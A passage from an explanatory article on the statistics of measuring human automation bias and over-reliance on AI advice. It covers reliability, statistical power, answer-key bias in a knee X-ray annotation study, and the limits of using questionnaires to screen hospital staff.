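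Ellis also argues that the usual minimum reliability of 0.70 or 0.80 has no firm basis in research on groups. A test for a difference between two groups is still possible when the reliability is 0.10, but it needs 388 people instead of the 42 it would need with a perfect measure. Researchers could in principle detect the effect of a belief with one failure per person, but few have recruited enough people.

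### Strong effects on average, small differences between people

Automation bias is easy to demonstrate in a group, but a strong average effect, like the one in Skitka's flight task, does not necessarily separate prone people from careful ones. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) showed in *The reliability paradox* that tasks with robust average effects often rank individuals poorly. *Reliability and statistical power* gives the example of the Stroop task, in which people take longer to name the colour of blue ink when the ink spells the word "red". The delay shows up even in small samples, but a person's delay on one day poorly predicts their delay on another because nearly everyone shows the effect to a similar degree.

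Subtracting unaided errors from aided errors makes the measure even less reliable, because the difference between two noisy counts is noisier than either. If the two counts each have a reliability of 0.60, correlate at 0.40, and vary equally from person to person, their difference has a reliability of (0.60 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.33. A researcher who uses this difference to measure automation bias therefore needs more cases than one who only counts errors. It may be better to keep the counts separate and test whether belief predicts aided errors among people with equal unaided scores, though noise in the unaided count limits this method too.

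### What a null result can mean

A study needs about 123 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an observed correlation of 0.25, and about 347 people to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.15. With 17 people, as in the US Army study of aviators, only a correlation above about 0.48 is significant. A study of that size would detect a correlation of 0.25 about one time in six.

A non-significant result can mean that belief has no link with errors, that the sample was too small, that the error count was too noisy, or that almost everyone or almost no one made the error. The confidence interval helps to separate these explanations. If 400 people show a correlation of zero, the interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.10, which rules out any observed link of practical size. With 50 people, it runs from about −0.28 to 0.28, which rules out very little.

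If each error score is based on one decision, even a narrow interval around zero does not rule out an important link between the belief and errors. For single judgments in the aircraft task, the correlation between trust in AI and following wrong advice was about 0.03, and at most about 0.11. Under the assumptions in the table, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.08 in single judgments, which is within that range.

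The programming experiment by Pitts and colleagues has the same problem in a smaller sample. They suggest that their pre-task questionnaires may have failed to predict over-reliance because it develops during the interaction rather than arising from existing traits. That may be true, but with six misleading recommendations per student and a true correlation of 0.30, the table gives an expected correlation of only 0.15. A study of 50 students would fail to detect a correlation that small about four times out of five.

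Researchers sometimes correct for noise by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This enlarges the uncertainty along with the estimate. In a study of 200 people with one failure each, an observed correlation of 0.08 has a 95% interval of −0.06 to 0.22. With the reliabilities assumed above, the correction multiplies the estimate and both ends of the interval by about four, giving 0.32 with an interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.9. Ellis adds that alpha is generally a lower bound on reliability, so a correction based on it can be too large.

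### When the answer key is in doubt

The calculations so far assume that researchers know which advice was wrong. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested what happens when they do not. Fifty-one Hungarian secondary-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once alone and once with an AI, in random order and 28 days apart. In the AI session, students gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. The researchers took the images from a public collection and chose them so that the AI's diagnosis matched the collection's label on 35 of the 50.

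A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the images without seeing the collection's labels. They placed 23 of the 50 in a doubtful grade between healthy and arthritic. Among the other 27, they found arthritis in five that the collection had labelled healthy.

| Answer key | Images | Over-reliance, as a share of all decisions | Share of wrong advice that students accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
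| Original labels | 50 | 15.6% | 52% |
| Original labels, clear images only | 27 | 11.4% | 44% |
| Panel's grades, clear images only | 27 | 7.8% | 35% |

Measured over-reliance fell by half, although the students made the same decisions. Part of the drop came from leaving out doubtful images and part from the new grades. The values in the last column depend on how many images the AI got wrong under each key. They fell less because the AI was also wrong less often on the clear images.

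The wrong answer key can bias the results as well as add noise. On three of the five relabelled images, the AI reported arthritis and the panel agreed. Students accepted the AI's answer in 101 of the 153 decisions about these images, and the original labels count all 101 as over-reliance. A questionnaire that predicted who accepts advice would therefore seem to predict errors on these images, even though the students were right according to the panel.

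The panel's grades may also be wrong. Agreement among its three members was 0.18 on the five-grade scale and 0.38 on the yes-or-no question, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Baltay and colleagues claim only that switching from one expert answer key to another changed the conclusions about reliance, not that the second key is correct.

The 15.6% also overstates how often the AI misled students. By the original labels, about 400 final decisions agreed with a wrong AI answer, but students changed a right answer to a wrong one only 59 times after seeing the AI's answer.

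The study measured personality rather than beliefs about machines, and the apparent predictor changed with the grading. Under the original labels, more extraverted students were significantly less accurate, but under the panel's grades the link reversed and was no longer significant. Students who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency to worry, accepted less of the wrong advice by the panel's grades (a correlation of −0.39), although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Neuroticism was linked to accuracy at least as strongly when students had no AI, so it probably has little to do with scepticism about machines. Baltay and colleagues draw no conclusion about personality from these results.

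This problem is worst where experts disagree, as they do about X-rays and tissue samples. Beck's emission figures and Pitts's programming problems largely avoid it because the researchers planted the mistakes themselves.

### Threats that all the scales share

The questionnaires are mostly about machines in general, but each error involves one machine and one task. Merritt and colleagues kept their 2019 complacency statements general on purpose. The 1993 scale mentions video recorders and library card catalogues, and people who have never used a device can't say much about trusting it. General statements won't go out of date, but respondents may have different machines in mind when they answer, as with the word "technology" in the propensity scales.

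Merritt and colleagues specified that the respondent is busy, because they expected that otherwise nearly everyone would claim to monitor automation often and the answers would hardly differ.

Researchers can also accidentally give a questionnaire too late, so that the task affects the answers. Baltay's students completed the personality questionnaire in the session without AI, to keep the two sessions about equally long. The 24 students who used the AI first had therefore already encountered its mistakes. Those mistakes probably don't affect a personality trait, but they might change a belief that machines are accurate.

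Two questionnaires can also correlate because some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. If this tendency accounts for 10% of the variation in each questionnaire's scores, it adds 0.10 to the correlation between them. It therefore inflates correlations between beliefs and stated trust, but it does not affect error counts from a computer log, whose correlations with beliefs are too low for a different reason. Part of the gap between these correlations would remain even if a belief were equally linked to trust and errors.

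Researchers can measure reliance in many ways, which leaves room for selective reporting. Raees and Papangelis list 13 behavioural measures in the experiments they reviewed, from the agreement fraction to relative self-reliance. If a scale predicted none of them, and the measures were independent, a researcher who tried all 13 would have almost a 50% chance of at least one significant result. The measures overlap, so the real chance is lower, but many of the scales also have two parts, which doubles the number of tests. Small samples also exaggerate the correlations that reach significance. If the real correlation is 0.15, every significant result in the expected direction from a sample of 50 will be nearly twice that size or larger.

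Researchers can prevent much of this by registering the scale, the outcome and the expected direction before they collect data. Baltay and colleagues, who had not registered their own study, recommend this for traits and also recommend that researchers publish how they built the answer key.

### Using scores to choose or train staff

Suppose that a hospital wants to use a belief questionnaire to find the staff most likely to follow wrong advice from a diagnostic aid, and that the correlation between scores and errors is 0.20. If both follow a bell curve, the chance that someone above the median on the scale is also above the median in errors is

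1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. For r = 0.20 this is about 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Of 100 applicants, the hospital would turn away the 50 with the highest scores. About 28 of these would have made more errors than the median applicant, and 22 would have made fewer. Another 22 error-prone applicants would get the job.

Screening only for extreme scores helps a little. About 64% of the applicants with the highest tenth of scores would make more errors than the median, so the hospital would still be wrong about more than a third of them.

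A study's correlation understates the value of a screen in one respect. A hospital cares about errors over years, so noise in the error count matters less to it than to an experiment that records only a handful. In the earlier example, the scale would correlate at 0.24 with a person's long-run tendency to err, but a study with one failure per person would find only 0.08. Even so, a correlation of 0.24 raises the 56% only to 58%.

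Rejecting the top-scoring half would lower the average number of errors by about 0.16 standard deviations. The standard deviation in Skitka's flight task was about two errors, so the reduction would be about a third of an error out of six opportunities. Her training about automation bias lowered commission errors by 1.25 without excluding anyone, though it did not lower omission errors. In the life-support task, letting students see the aid fail early on also cut later errors sharply.

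Screening could also reject applicants who would have made fewer mistakes overall, if a high score mainly means that a person accepts more advice of every kind, like X in the example of three people and 100 cases. And applicants who want the job can easily guess that they should not agree that automated systems are always accurate.

Using the scores to decide who gets training avoids the unfairness, but training only the high scorers would miss about 44% of the more error-prone half. When the training is short, such as a demonstration of the aid failing, it makes more sense to give it to everyone.

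A hospital that needs to identify individuals would probably learn more from watching them use an aid that sometimes fails than from the questionnaire. Under the assumptions above, a person's result on ten planted failures would correlate at about 0.73 (√0.53) with their long-run tendency, compared with 0.24 for the questionnaire. One planted failure would do slightly better than the questionnaire, at 0.32 (√0.10). These figures assume that a person's behaviour in one session is typical of them. The advice-taking results give some reason to doubt this, so it would be better to spread the failures over several days.
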